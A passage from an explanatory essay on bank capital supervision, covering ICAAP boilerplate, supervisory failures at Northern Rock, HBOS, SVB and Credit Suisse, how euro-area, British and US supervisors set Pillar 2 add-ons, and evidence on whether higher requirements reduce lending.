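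Supervisors supply templates too. The FSA published one for complex firms and another for smaller ones, with the headings it expected to find. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which now supervises the country's banks, publishes economic scenarios. Katalysys' *The 2025 ICAAP Scenarios* recommends them as a benchmark for banks outside the main stress test. A small bank can use them instead of forecasting interest rates itself, but they leave out local risks. The PRA's updated statement of what it expects from an ICAAP is at least 35 pages long (PRA, 2026).

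Germany's banking associations anticipated this problem in a letter, *Comments regarding the multi-year plan on SSM Guides on ICAAP/ILAAP* (Krob and Schilling, 2017). They warned of a risk that "the supervisor simply prescribes the ICAAP". Banks would then need a second system for their real decisions and would find it even harder to show that they used the official one. The associations had an obvious interest in fewer rules. They also called it exaggerated to measure every division against ICAAP projections, and they opposed detailed requirements on pay in the guide. So they objected both to the detail that encourages boilerplate and to some of the uses that would prevent it. Their warning is still plausible, and the copied passages that the ECB found in 2019 fit it well.

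### Asking for decisions instead of descriptions

The ECB (2025) sent banks a reminder of its expectations in February 2025. In the July 2026 version, it asks for evidence that the ICAAP has influenced concrete decisions, such as those on pay, product prices, capital allocation and individual loans. Banks must also show how they considered their capital position, in good and bad scenarios, when they set their dividends. Supervisors can use this evidence to check whether a bank meets the Basel Committee's test of use.

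The ECB also tells banks that it would rather see the documents managers already use, and that it doesn't expect a special "ICAAP report". Since the 2025 cycle, banks have sent in new or revised policies, validation reports and stress tests during the year, as these come into use, and only the key documents are due each March. A paper that a risk committee discussed in September is less likely to be boilerplate than one written for a deadline in March, and supervisors can compare it with the minutes of the meeting.

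Banks will also have less guidance to copy from. In June 2026 the ECB withdrew about 40 of its roughly 130 guides, letters and other supervisory publications as outdated or superseded, and stressed that the rest aren't binding. According to PwC Legal's *ECB-SSM redraws the boundary between prudential rules and supervisory expectations* (2026), a bank's departure from a guide shouldn't by itself provoke a supervisory reaction. This helps only if banks believe it, and a risk manager who has seen colleagues criticised for leaving something out may still cover every point, binding or not.

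Banks can also write boilerplate about how they use the ICAAP. If a supervisor asks for examples of decisions, a bank can keep three good ones on file and send them every year. The bank would find it harder to prepare if the supervisor chose the decisions. The team for the shipbuilding bank could pick ten recent loans to the yards' suppliers and compare the interest rate on each with the rate implied by the bank's capital figures. If the two were unrelated, the team would know that the loan officers weren't using the ICAAP, even if the bank had claimed in its chapter on pricing that they were.

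## What supervisory review missed in four bank failures

An honest internal assessment can still omit the risk that ruins the bank, or the supervisor can read about that risk and do too little. Official inquiries into four failures let us compare the banks on the same questions. None of the measures in the last column worked in time.

| Bank | Had it assessed the fatal risk? | Had the supervisor seen it? | What did the supervisor require? |
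|---|---|---|---|
| Northern Rock, 2007 | Not the closure of all its funding markets | Hardly | Nothing that made its funding safe |
| HBOS, 2008 | Not adequately | Only in part | Too little |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 2023 | Yes, but it changed the assumptions | Yes, but underrated it | Improvements to its risk management |
| Credit Suisse, 2023 | Poorly; it struggled to forecast withdrawals | Yes | Capital, liquidity, better controls and limits on business |

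### Northern Rock

Northern Rock was a British mortgage bank that relied unusually heavily on wholesale markets, meaning it borrowed from investors and other financial firms rather than ordinary savers. The Irish Times' *Northern Rock ups dividend 30%* reported that it got over 70% of its funding this way. When those markets froze in August 2007, the bank couldn't replace the borrowing that fell due and had to turn to the Bank of England. From 14 to 17 September, savers queued to withdraw their money in the first run on a British bank's retail deposits since Victorian times.

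Northern Rock's directors later told Parliament that they hadn't foreseen all their funding markets closing at once. Eighteen months before the run, a panel at the bank's supervisor, the FSA, had decided that Northern Rock merited the lightest form of supervision and lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA* (2008). The FSA's internal auditors found that the team responsible paid too little attention to the bank's business model as markets worsened. Key meetings also went unrecorded, according to the news report *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*.

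The FSA's chairman, Callum McCarthy, admitted that its stress tests had left out a general crisis in credit markets, but called the consequences of the credit crunch "nearly impossible" to predict (*FSA under fire over Northern Rock*). This is a weak defence, because supervisors could have asked what a bank so dependent on wholesale lenders would do if they stopped lending, without predicting when the crisis would come. The House of Commons *Select Committee on Treasury Fifth Report* blamed Northern Rock's directors first, for a "reckless business model", but also concluded that the FSA had "systematically failed in its regulatory duty".

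Meanwhile, the bank's capital requirement was about to fall. In June 2007 the FSA allowed Northern Rock to use its own models to calculate credit risk under Basel II, and such models gave ordinary mortgages low risk weights. If a model cuts the weight on a £100,000 mortgage from 50% to 15%, the 8% minimum falls from £4,000 to £1,200. Northern Rock expected to have spare capital, and in July it announced a 30% higher dividend and a plan to buy back shares. It cancelled the dividend after the run, so the dividend did no damage, but the episode shows how narrow the FSA's approval was. The models may well have been right about whether homeowners would repay the bank, but they did not estimate whether the bank's own lenders would keep lending.

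Mayes argues in *Lessons from the Northern Rock Episode* that regulators had concentrated on capital for 20 years and that adopting Basel II may have distracted them further.

### HBOS

The Irish Times had contrasted Northern Rock with HBOS, a much larger British bank that got only about half its funding from wholesale markets. Fourteen months later, on 1 October 2008, HBOS was close to being unable to pay its debts and asked the Bank of England for emergency loans. The official report, FCA and PRA's *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), finds that a lack of liquidity triggered the failure but largely reflected concerns about the bank's solvency.

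More capital would therefore have helped HBOS more than Northern Rock. Suppose a bank has £100 million of loans and £5 million of capital, and its lenders think it could lose between £2 million and £8 million. They have good reason to withdraw their money. If the bank had £10 million of capital, they could be just as unsure about the losses and still expect to be repaid.

But a supervisor has to suspect the losses before asking for capital to cover them. According to the report on HBOS's failure, the FSA "did not appreciate the full extent of the risks" and didn't do enough to intervene before it was too late (quoted in Jones 2015, *HBOS report*). The report places ultimate responsibility on the board and senior managers, who relied on continuous growth and failed to challenge a flawed business model. Such growth also makes problems harder for a supervisor to spot, because new loans rarely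 default in their first months. A bank that keeps adding them can report a low share of bad loans even while lending to weaker borrowers.

### Interest rate risk and the 15% test

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed largely because of interest rate risk in the banking book, which Basel leaves to Pillar 2. Under the Basel Committee's standard, a bank calculates how far its economic value of equity (the present value of its assets minus the present value of its liabilities) would fall in six interest rate scenarios. If the largest fall exceeds 15% of Tier 1 capital, the supervisor should look more closely at the bank, but the bank's capital requirement doesn't automatically rise.

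Suppose a bank has $15 billion of Tier 1 capital and $40 billion of bonds with a duration of five years. Duration measures how sensitive a bond's price is to interest rates. The percentage loss is roughly the duration multiplied by the rise in rates, so if rates rise by two percentage points:

loss ≈ $40 billion × 5 × 0.02 = $4 billion

That is 27% of Tier 1 capital, far above the warning line of $2.25 billion. A rise of just over one percentage point would reach that line.

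The calculation leaves out any protection from the bank's deposits. But if depositors keep their money in accounts that pay little interest, those deposits become more valuable to the bank as rates rise. If the bank assumes that $40 billion of deposits behave like debt with a duration of two and a half years, it can count a gain of $40 billion × 2.5 × 0.02 = $2 billion. This cuts the net loss to $2 billion, or 13% of Tier 1 capital. The bank is then below the threshold without having sold any bonds, but its actual risk still depends on whether the depositors stay.

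### Silicon Valley Bank

SVB served technology companies and their investors. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's own review, the bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and invested the new deposits mainly in long-term securities. Most of the deposits exceeded the deposit insurance limit, so depositors had strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

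The bank had measured its interest rate risk and had repeatedly exceeded its own limits on that risk since 2017. In April 2022 it responded by assuming that its deposits would stay longer, as in the calculation above. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* says this change was poorly supported and did not reduce the risk on the balance sheet. From March to July 2022 the bank also removed its hedges against rising rates. Its managers were watching a different measure, the next year's interest income, and worried more about falling rates. A board committee received reports of the breaches, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that the full board knew about them.

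Examiners could see the breaches in 2020, 2021 and 2022. They raised some concerns about interest rate risk orally or in written advice, but kept rating the bank satisfactory in this area and issued no formal finding on it until November 2022, after the bank itself had reported that its income would fall. A single examiner had two to three weeks to cover interest rate risk and the investment portfolio, sometimes along with other subjects. When SVB outgrew its supervisory category in 2021, the supervisory team expanded from about eight people to 20, but it postponed a full examination of interest rate risk until the third quarter of 2023 to look at governance and liquidity first. In February 2023, staff briefed the Federal Reserve's Board on the effects of rising rates and specifically mentioned SVB, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*.

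Supervisors were quicker to criticise the bank's handling of liquidity. In November 2021 they issued six findings, including unrealistic assumptions about deposits and an inadequate plan for raising emergency cash, but they still considered the bank's actual liquidity sufficient. By August 2022 the bank's own stress test showed it about $18 billion short of what it would need in a 30-day crisis. In October the bank changed two of the test's assumptions, which reduced the estimated need by about $13 billion. Supervisors knew this and planned to check the changes the following year. They also spent more than seven months preparing an enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

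On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. Depositors withdrew over $40 billion the next day. The bank expected them to withdraw more than $100 billion on 10 March, when regulators closed it. It had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers.

Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, told Congress that supervisors had neither prioritised their findings nor properly directed them at the risks that sank SVB (House Oversight Committee (2023)). The institute has an interest in this argument because banks want fewer findings. The argument is convincing for interest rate risk, on which supervisors issued one formal finding, four months before the bank failed. It is less convincing for liquidity, because supervisors identified weaknesses in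 2021 that proved important in the run, but they didn't enforce those findings. The Federal Reserve says that SVB's board often treated supervisory findings as a compliance exercise, much as some European banks treat the ICAAP.

The comparison with Europe has limits, because US supervisors mainly rate banks and issue findings. SVB had no capital add-on based on an ICAAP, and its supervisors gave its capital the highest available rating a few months before it failed. The Federal Reserve also lists the lack of regulations on interest rate risk among the obstacles its examiners faced. A European supervisor would have had more tools, including an add-on. But a European bank can also choose optimistic assumptions about its deposits, and its supervisor would still have to notice and object.

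### Credit Suisse

The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, found serious weaknesses at Credit Suisse. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews of the bank and recorded 382 points requiring action, of which it classed 113 as high-risk or critical. FINMA's *Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis* (2023) also reports 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank and three against individuals since 2012. FINMA ordered better controls and restricted some kinds of business. By the end of 2022, 11 of the 13 executive board members were new. But the bank often fixed a weakness in one division and left it in others, and the scandals continued.

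FINMA also set the bank a higher capital target, because its stress tests showed that the bank's strategy and appetite for risk called for more than the usual requirement. From the end of 2020 the target for the Tier 1 ratio was 18.2%, up from 14.3%, and FINMA later raised it to 20%. This resembled the European P2G more than the P2R, since the bank could fall below the target for reasons outside its control, and it did so in 2022. The bank disclosed a separate add-on that FINMA had imposed after the collapse of Greensill, a finance company the bank did business with, but it didn't disclose the 20% target, so investors couldn't see how worried the supervisor was.

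At the end of 2022, Credit Suisse had a CET1 ratio of 14.1%, clearly above its requirement. It had also had plenty of liquid assets that summer, partly because FINMA had demanded them. On 1 October, rumours spread on social media that a large investment bank was about to collapse, and clients withdrew CHF 138 billion in the last quarter of the year. Credit Suisse raised CHF 4 billion of new capital in the same quarter, which made it more solvent, but clients who doubted the bank could easily move their deposits by phone or computer and had no reason to wait. Withdrawals accelerated again in March 2023, after the US bank failures and after the chair of the Saudi National Bank, a major shareholder, said it would invest no more. On 19 March the authorities announced that UBS would take over Credit Suisse.

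Capital did matter to some extent. The group's main operating company, which owned the foreign subsidiaries, was weaker than the group as a whole, and its CET1 ratio fell to 9.7% in the third quarter of 2022. Swiss law had obliged FINMA to relax the requirements for this company, and FINMA had also let it delay writing down some of its subsidiaries. As a result, the bank had less room to shrink its investment bank when it finally wanted to. A parliamentary inquiry criticised the delayed write-downs because the relief had no limit in time or amount, and FINMA has acknowledged the criticism. In its own report, FINMA maintains that the company's weakness restricted the bank's options but didn't cause the loss of confidence.

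When FINMA (2023) announced the report, it argued that it had "exhausted its options and legal powers". It wants to be able to fine banks, publish its enforcement cases regularly and hold named managers responsible for particular tasks. A supervisor under criticism has a reason to blame the law, but these proposals do fit FINMA's account that the bank's managers didn't fix what it told them to fix. Its plan to use capital add-ons "even more systematically" fits less well, since Credit Suisse met its capital requirements and failed anyway. An add-on might still push a board to act sooner if it were binding and public, which the 20% target was not.

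### Not seeing, not acting and using the wrong remedy

The remedy depends on which part of the review failed. At Northern Rock, and to a large extent at HBOS, supervisors didn't see how dangerous the bank's business model was. Stronger powers would have made little difference, because the FSA had no plan to use them. The regulator needed supervisors with the time and confidence to ask how a profitable, growing bank might fail.

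At SVB, supervisors saw that the bank had broken limits and failed stress tests, but they were slow to act. Deadlines might have helped. For example, a rule could require a bank that breaks its own interest rate risk limit two quarters in a row to reduce the risk by a fixed date, even if supervisors haven't agreed on a new rating. The bank might respond by setting looser limits, but it would then have to defend them openly.

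At Credit Suisse, FINMA saw the problems and acted, but capital could only absorb the resulting losses. It couldn't make the bank well run or stop clients from leaving. Hernández de Cos, the head of the Bank for International Settlements, draws a similar conclusion from the failures of 2023. *Streamlining financial regulation while safeguarding stability and tackling new risks* (Hernández de Cos, 2026) lists interest rate risk, liquidity, business models and governance as areas where supervision could often improve. Extra capital helps mainly with interest rate risk.

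### The failures that didn't happen

Supervisors can reply that their successes are invisible. If a bank sells its riskiest bonds because an examiner insisted, no inquiry follows, and the correspondence usually stays confidential. Even after a failure, it is hard to say what better supervision would have achieved. Hector Sants, then the FSA's chief executive, conceded that its supervision of Northern Rock had fallen below an acceptable standard, but called it "impossible to judge" whether this had affected the outcome, according to Langton's *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse* (2008).

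The reply is correct about what these four cases can measure. Suppose ten banks are heading for failure and supervisors save eight. Inquiries into the other two will probably find supervision at fault in both. If supervisors had saved none, inquiries into all ten would probably find the same. Supervision would look equally bad either way, although in the first situation it prevented 80% of the failures. Even Tarullo, a critic of bank supervision, warns against reading too much into a few case studies.

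But a supervisor could give the same reply after any failure, however careless the review had been, so the reply can't show that review works either. It also doesn't excuse particular mistakes, such as leaving SVB's interest rate risk to one examiner. To estimate how often review prevents a failure, researchers would have to compare similar banks that received different amounts of supervision, including the many that never got into trouble.

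## Supervisory judgement and differences between supervisors

A different supervisor might have given the same bank a different add-on. Whether that is a problem depends on the reason, so it helps to distinguish discretion, judgement and inconsistency, terms that people often use interchangeably. Discretion is the freedom the law leaves a supervisor, for example to choose any add-on between 10 and 25 basis points. Judgement is how the supervisor weighs the evidence when making that choice. Inconsistency is a difference in treatment that is not explained by any relevant difference between the banks.

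Suppose a second bank has the same balance sheet as the shipbuilding bank, including the loans to companies that depend on the yards. A lower add-on would be justified if the government guaranteed a third of those loans, or if the bank were already cutting them under a supervisor's order, but not if its supervisors were just more lenient or hadn't had time to read the loan files. Outsiders can't tell which of these reasons explains a lower add-on, because the scores are confidential.

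The Basel Committee accepts that "discretionary elements within the supervisory review process are inevitable" (quoted in Oprica and Bobeică).

### Three ways of setting an add-on

The Basel rules contain no formula for the size of an add-on, and countries have developed their own methods. *Proportionality under Pillar 2 of the Basel framework* (2019), a Financial Stability Institute survey of 16 jurisdictions, found that all had the main elements of Pillar 2 but differed in how they calculated add-ons and in which risks the add-ons were meant to cover. Some authorities gave supervisors explicit guidance on how to use judgement, while others left them more freedom. The Basel Committee's overview of the same year describes its members' practices, with case studies, but doesn't set out a common method.

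The ECB derives its capital add-ons from supervisors' scores. Dahlgren, Himino and colleagues (2023) call the leading role of the overall risk assessment unique to the ECB in *Assessment of the European Central Bank's Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process*, a report the ECB commissioned from outside experts. In Britain and the United States, supervisors set capital in a separate exercise and respond to the weaknesses they find mainly by ordering banks to fix them.

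Britain's PRA estimates how much a bank could lose from each risk that Pillar 1 doesn't cover sufficiently. For the shipbuilding bank, which has €35 billion of risk-weighted assets, the PRA might estimate €450 million for concentrated lending and €250 million for interest rates. The add-on would be €700 million, or 2% of risk-weighted assets.

The PRA can also require extra capital from a bank with significantly weak governance or risk management. Under its policy, the extra amount is 10% to 40% of the CET1 that the bank needs for its Pillar 1 minimum and its add-on. For the shipbuilding bank, these two requirements total 10% of risk-weighted assets, of which at least 56.25% must be CET1, so the extra capital would be between 0.56% and 2.25% of risk-weighted assets, or €197 million to €788 million. The upper figure is larger than the whole add-on for the risks the PRA has tried to measure.

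In the United States, the add-on for large banks comes entirely from a stress test. The Federal Reserve takes the projected fall in a bank's CET1 ratio in a severe scenario, adds a year of planned dividends and applies a minimum of 2.5%. If the shipbuilding bank's ratio fell by 3.5 percentage points and its planned dividends equalled another 0.5 points, its stress capital buffer would be 4%. This replaces the 2.5% conservation buffer that other banks have, so the bank-specific part is 1.5%, or €525 million.

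| | Euro area | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the figure come from? | Supervisors' scores | Estimated losses from each risk | Losses in an official scenario |
| Who uses the most judgement? | The bank's supervisory team | Staff who estimate the losses and assess governance | Staff who write the scenario and build the models |
| Does weak governance raise it? | Yes, through the scores | Yes, through a separate charge | No |
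| Would it reflect dependence on one shipyard? | Yes, if the team notices | Yes, if the estimate for concentration picks it up | Probably not |

The American method treats banks most alike because it applies the same scenario and models to all of them. It still depends on the judgement of the people who design the test, and if they overlook a risk, the test misses it at every bank.

### Too lenient or too uniform?

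In 2023 two outside reviews looked at how the ECB used its discretion. The expert group finished its review first, after seven months in which it held more than 70 meetings, studied over 85 documents and surveyed banks and supervisors. It found no evidence that the ECB had given good scores to banks that later failed, but it thought supervisors had too little room for judgement.

When European supervision began, it had to combine many national traditions, and very detailed methods helped make the results consistent. Dahlgren and colleagues point out that EU law and guidelines never required so much uniformity. Supervisors had to fill in software templates for every area of risk, including minor ones, which left less time for studying the biggest risks. Worries about legal challenges and personal liability also discouraged them from concentrating on those. Dahlgren and colleagues wanted scores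 to differ more between banks and to change more readily.

They also called the method then used to set the P2R "conceptually weak", because it combined an overall score with figures from banks' ICAAPs. According to Kitco's *ECB told not to take banks' word for it when assessing risk* (2023), they warned that banks' self-assessments are often biased, and may become more biased when the results help determine a capital requirement.

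The second review, *EU:s tillsyn av bankernas kreditrisk* (2023) by the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, covers the 2021 cycle and a sample of ten banks that had problems with bad loans. The auditors found that the supervisors' assessments of credit risk were mostly of good quality. Their main complaint was that the ECB did not set proportionately higher requirements for riskier banks, and that its method gave no assurance that capital covered each bank's individual risks.

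Cyprus Mail's *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023) reports that supervisors chose add-ons at the bottom of the permitted range for the riskiest banks, so a safer bank could face a higher requirement. This can happen whenever the ranges for different risk scores overlap. Suppose a score of 3 allows an add-on of 2% to 2.75%, and a score of 4, which means higher risk, allows 2.5% to 3.5%. Two teams could both follow the method, yet a strict one could give the safer bank 2.75% while a lenient one gave the riskier bank 2.5%.

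The ECB (2023) replied that capital requirements needn't rise in proportion to risk, because ordering a bank to fix a problem may work better than requiring more capital. It added that putting an exact figure on every risk could create "a false sense of precision". Both points are reasonable in general, but the auditors had also found banks with high, long-standing credit risk and persistent control weaknesses where the ECB had not stepped up its other measures either. A stronger remedy therefore can't explain the low add-ons at those banks.

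The ECB added that the European Banking Authority (EBA) had no outstanding recommendations about its method. This is weak support, because the European Court of Auditors noted that the EBA hadn't assessed how the new method was being applied.

The auditors also objected that the ECB treated banks unequally when it pressed them to set aside more money for old bad loans, because it gave banks with a larger share of such loans more time. The ECB answered that the banks were in different situations and that moving too fast could have hurt the wider economy. It also pointed to a 48% fall in bad loans between early 2017 and the end of 2020. Because the ECB had a reason for the difference, its treatment of the banks wasn't plainly inconsistent by the definition above. But banks that had let the problem grow got longer to deal with it.

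The audit can't show how lenient the ECB is in general. It covers one cycle, the first under a method the ECB has since replaced, and the auditors chose the ten banks because they had problems. Still, both the audit and the expert group's report described supervisors who were reluctant to single out the worst banks, though the experts wanted more judgement and the auditors wanted requirements that followed risk more closely.

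### How supervisors adjust the scores

Oprica and Bobeică used the ECB's confidential scores from 2016 to 2024 to measure judgement directly, as the difference between a bank's final overall score and the simple average it starts from. If a bank scores 3 for its business model and 2 each for governance, capital and liquidity, the automatic score is 2.25. If the supervisors then give it an overall 3, their judgement has added 0.75.

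On average, judgement accounted for 41% of the change when a bank's overall score improved and 47% when it worsened. The automatic score accounted for the rest. These figures understate the role of judgement, because supervisors also use it to set the four scores that are averaged to produce the automatic score.

To find out what drives the adjustments, the study relates each year's change in judgement to changes in the bank's scores. It controls for financial indicators such as bad loans and profits, and for economic conditions such as growth and inflation. The main estimate uses 474 yearly changes at 99 banks. A negative figure in the third column below means supervisors gave the score less weight than the simple average does.

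| Score | Weight in the automatic score | Average adjustment | Resulting weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business model | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.10 |
| Governance | 0.25 | −0.08 | 0.17 |
| Capital | 0.25 | −0.09 | 0.16 |
| Liquidity | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0.07 |
| Credit risk | None of its own | +0.11 | 0.11 |

The first four resulting weights add up to about 0.5. If all four scores worsened by a full grade and nothing else changed, the automatic score would also worsen by a full grade, but the overall score would worsen by only about half a grade, which is the smoothing the study reports.

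Credit risk affects the capital score, and supervisors count it again when they set the overall score. Oprica and Bobeică think this is sensible because a simple average lets a good result in one area cancel out a bad one in another. A bank with plenty of cash can still fail if its borrowers don't repay. From 2021 to 2024, supervisors gave credit risk more weight when they downgraded a bank than when they upgraded one. They found no systematic difference between large and small banks.

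The smoothing may also have a less flattering explanation, which is inertia. A team that left last year's overall score unchanged, whatever happened to its components, would also produce negative adjustments. A separate estimate tested for this by including the previous year's score. That score mattered, but the four components still counted for less than 0.25 each, so inertia is probably only part of the explanation. It also wouldn't explain the extra weight on credit risk.

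Patterns common to all banks explain only 20% to 30% of the changes in judgement. The rest may come from supervisors' knowledge of a particular bank or from differences between supervisors, and the study can't separate the two. The ECB could do so by giving the same file to two teams and comparing their scores.

In the United States, federal and state examiners take turns at many of the same banks, so researchers can compare how the two treat the same bank. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), which Oprica and Bobeică cite, Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners were tougher, although both applied identical rules. They attributed the gap to differences in incentives and in how the agencies were set up. It is therefore risky to assume that all the unexplained judgement in Europe reflects local knowledge.

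The study also found that when a bank's overall score worsened by one full grade, its P2R was about 0.27 percentage points higher, all else being equal. For the shipbuilding bank, that is €95 million. The link was strong from 2021 onwards, but the study found no clear effect before then. So requirements tend to rise when a bank's score worsens, though this doesn't settle the auditors' question of whether they rise enough. Common factors explain about 30% of the changes in the P2R. The study also leaves out orders to fix problems, which supervisors may use instead of higher capital requirements.

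Supervisors who agree with one another can still be wrong. They gave liquidity the least weight of the four elements, which the study attributes to the ample cash in the banking system. But the weight was just as low in 2021–24, a period that includes the runs on Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse. No large euro-area bank failed in that way, so the low weight may have been right for the banks in the study. Even so, the example shows that supervisors can collectively keep playing down a risk while it is causing banks elsewhere to fail.

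### What the European Banking Authority can and can't align

The ECB can compare its own teams' decisions, but national authorities supervise the smaller banks, and countries such as Sweden are outside the ECB's system. The EBA tries to make all these supervisors' practices more consistent.

It does so mainly by issuing guidelines on how to carry out the SREP. Supervisors must tell the EBA whether they comply and, if not, explain why. The EBA also organises peer reviews, in which staff from the EBA and national authorities examine how several supervisors apply a rule, publish what they find and recommend improvements. They check two years later whether the supervisors have acted.

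On 26 June 2026 the EBA published revised SREP guidelines, which apply from January 2027. According to A&O Shearman's *EBA final revised guidelines on SREP and supervisory stress testing* (2026), they bring all the SREP provisions into one text, including those on computer risk, which used to have separate guidelines. They add material on environmental and social factors, operational resilience and branches of non-EU banks. They also clarify how add-ons should interact with the output floor, and link each supervisory measure more clearly to the part of the assessment that led to it. Supervisors have two months after the translations appear to report whether they comply.

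These changes should reduce some kinds of inconsistency. Two authorities that handle the output floor differently could ask identical banks for different amounts of capital even if they agree about the banks' risks, and a common rule can fix that. The link between findings and measures should also make it easier to see why a bank received a particular order.

Guidelines can't make two supervisors draw the same conclusion from the same loan files. One may expect a shipyard that borrowed from the bank to find a new customer, and the other may not. The EBA hasn't tried to remove such differences. In the introduction to its previous guidelines, quoted by Dahlgren and colleagues, it said that it did not want to impose "restrictive granular" procedures and that scores were based on supervisory judgement. It also doesn't set any bank's capital add-on, and a supervisor that decides not to follow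 a guideline only has to explain why to the EBA.

### Guides that create no obligations

The ECB's own guides have even less legal force. When it withdrew some of them on the same day in June, the ECB confirmed that its publications create no legal obligations beyond those in EU and national law.

In *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision* (2026), Frank Elderson, the vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, writes that a guide can't serve as "an automatic proxy for compliance". This had always been the formal position, but banks often experienced it differently, since the people who wrote the guide also score the bank. To change this, Elderson says that a supervisor with a concern should discuss the underlying risk and explain how the concern relates to the law. The ECB plans to train most of its supervisors, and those of the national authorities, in using guides this way.

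The ECB also dropped a planned guide on governance and risk culture after receiving more than 1,000 comments, and will instead publish a report on good practices in early 2027. According to PwC Legal, a guide sets out what the ECB expects, while a report describes what supervisors have seen work at some banks, without suggesting that others must copy it.

The shipbuilding bank could therefore organise its risk committee unusually and defend the choice. PwC Legal advises banks to record why they depart from a guide and the evidence that their alternative works, because calling the guide "non-binding" won't satisfy a worried supervisor. Banks therefore have more freedom but also more to write down, and a small bank may well decide that following the guide is cheaper.

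### Rules or judgement

A firm rule for the shipbuilding bank might add 50 basis points to its requirement once loans to one industry exceed 20% of its lending. The bank could work out the cost before making the next loan. Every bank would face the same threshold, and a court could easily check whether the supervisor had applied it correctly. A supervisor would also find it easier to resist a persuasive chief executive, because the increase would not be negotiable.

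But the bank could stop at 19.9%, or classify its loans to the yards' suppliers as loans to the steel industry. A supervisor using judgement could look at who would default if the yards closed, whatever the loans were called. Judgement also lets supervisors respond to risks that nobody foresaw when writing the rule, such as depositors who can empty their accounts by phone within hours.

This argument for judgement depends on supervisors using it boldly when they need to. European supervisors appear to have been more cautious. They smoothed the overall scores and, according to the auditors, chose the lowest permitted add-ons for the riskiest banks. Smoothing can be wise, since a bank shouldn't have to change its plans every time an indicator moves. The low add-ons are harder to defend, because the permitted ranges were meant to let supervisors be strict with those banks.

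Rules would therefore be most useful where supervisors are most tempted to be lenient. The ECB could require an add-on from the upper half of the range for any bank with the worst score, unless the bank's supervisory team records a reason for an exception and a second team accepts it. Supervisors could still act early on a new risk, but they would have to justify leniency towards a bank they had already judged to be in trouble.

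## Whether bank-specific requirements change lending and risk-taking

The difference between an add-on of 1% and one of 2% matters only if banks respond to it. Suppose a bank has €12 billion of capital and €100 billion of loans to companies, all with a risk weight of 100%, and its supervisor tells it to reach a capital ratio of 13%. It has three basic options:

| What the bank does | Capital (€ billion) | Total loans (€ billion) | Risk-weighted assets (€ billion) | Ratio |
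|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 12 | 100 | 100 | 12% |
| Raises €1 billion from shareholders and repays debt with it | 13 | 100 | 100 | 13% |
| Shrinks its lending | 12 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 13% |
| Replaces €15.4 billion of company loans with mortgages that have a 50% weight | 12 | 100 | 92.3 | 13% |

New capital lets the bank absorb larger losses. The other two options leave companies with less credit. A bank with €15 billion of capital could comply without changing anything, because its ratio is already 15%. It would have less headroom, which is the gap between its actual ratio and the required one.

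Which option a bank chooses depends largely on the cost of capital. Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek (2014), in *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?*, argue that higher requirements reduce lending only if capital costs a bank more than debt. They say it might, because debt has tax advantages and because investors who can't see a bank's true condition tend to mark down its shares when it issues new ones. The economist Anat Admati and colleagues call it a fallacy that higher requirements force banks to lend less, since a bank can always replace some debt with capital. If banks do turn away profitable loans, something must be making capital expensive for them, so evidence on lending also bears on the dispute about cost.

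### Separating the requirement from the risk

Supervisors raise requirements on banks that worry them, and such banks might lend less even without the increase. Suppose the largest yard loses its main customer, the ECB raises the shipbuilding bank's P2R, and the bank's lending to local companies falls by 5%. The P2R may have caused the fall, but the yard's suppliers also want fewer loans when there are fewer ships to build, and the bank's managers may have become more cautious before they heard from the ECB. A researcher who only compared this bank with one in a thriving region would attribute the whole difference in lending to the P2R.

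Comparing two banks' lending to the same company avoids part of the problem. If the company needs less money, it should borrow less from both. If its credit shrinks more at the bank with the higher requirement, the company's own needs can't easily explain the difference.

De Jonghe, Dewachter and Ongena (2016), in *Bank Capital (Requirements) and Credit Supply*, did this for Belgium. They matched the country's register of company loans for 2012–15 with the Pillar 2 requirements that the National Bank of Belgium set for each bank every year and kept confidential. For bank *b*, firm *f* and quarter *t*, their equation is

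credit growth(*b,f,t*) = β₁ × actual ratio(*b,t*−1) + β₂ × actual ratio(*b,t*−4) + β₃ × required ratio(*b,t*−1) + β₄ × required ratio(*b,t*−4) + γ × bank controls(*b,t*−1) + ν(*f,t*) + ν(*b*) + ε(*b,f,t*)

The bank controls include size, profitability and deposit growth. The term ν(*f,t*) captures everything that affects the firm in that quarter, such as a lost order, and is the same for all of its banks. The term ν(*b*) captures permanent differences between banks, and ε is the unexplained remainder. The coefficient β₃ measures the effect of a higher requirement when the bank lets its headroom shrink. If the bank instead raises its actual ratio by the same amount to preserve its headroom, the effect is β₁ + β₃.

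The estimates come from about a million observations of 64,183 firms. When a bank's capital requirement was 1.5 percentage points higher, its credit to a firm grew by 0.19 percentage points less in the following quarter. If the bank also raised its actual capital ratio by 1.5 points, the reduction was 0.39 points. For a firm with a €10 million credit line, these reductions amount to €19,000 and €39,000. In the second case, the bank was also about 1.1 percentage points less likely to take on a new borrower.

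The effect varied widely between banks. A one-point increase in the capital requirement reduced quarterly credit growth by 0.25 points at small banks and by less than 0.08 at large ones. It reduced growth by 0.35 points at unprofitable banks and hardly at all at the most profitable ones. This is consistent with capital being expensive mainly for weak banks, which can't build it up from profits and would have to sell shares on poor terms. Banks also cut credit more to large and risky firms, where a single lending decision frees up more capital.

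The method controls for how much credit a firm wants but not for why the supervisor acted. If the National Bank of Belgium raised a requirement because a bank was deteriorating, that bank might have cut its lending anyway, and ν(*b*) doesn't capture a change in the bank's condition. The method also measures only the difference in lending between banks. If one bank cuts a firm's credit by €1 million and another lends it €1 million more, the measured gap is €2 million even though the firm's total credit hasn't changed.

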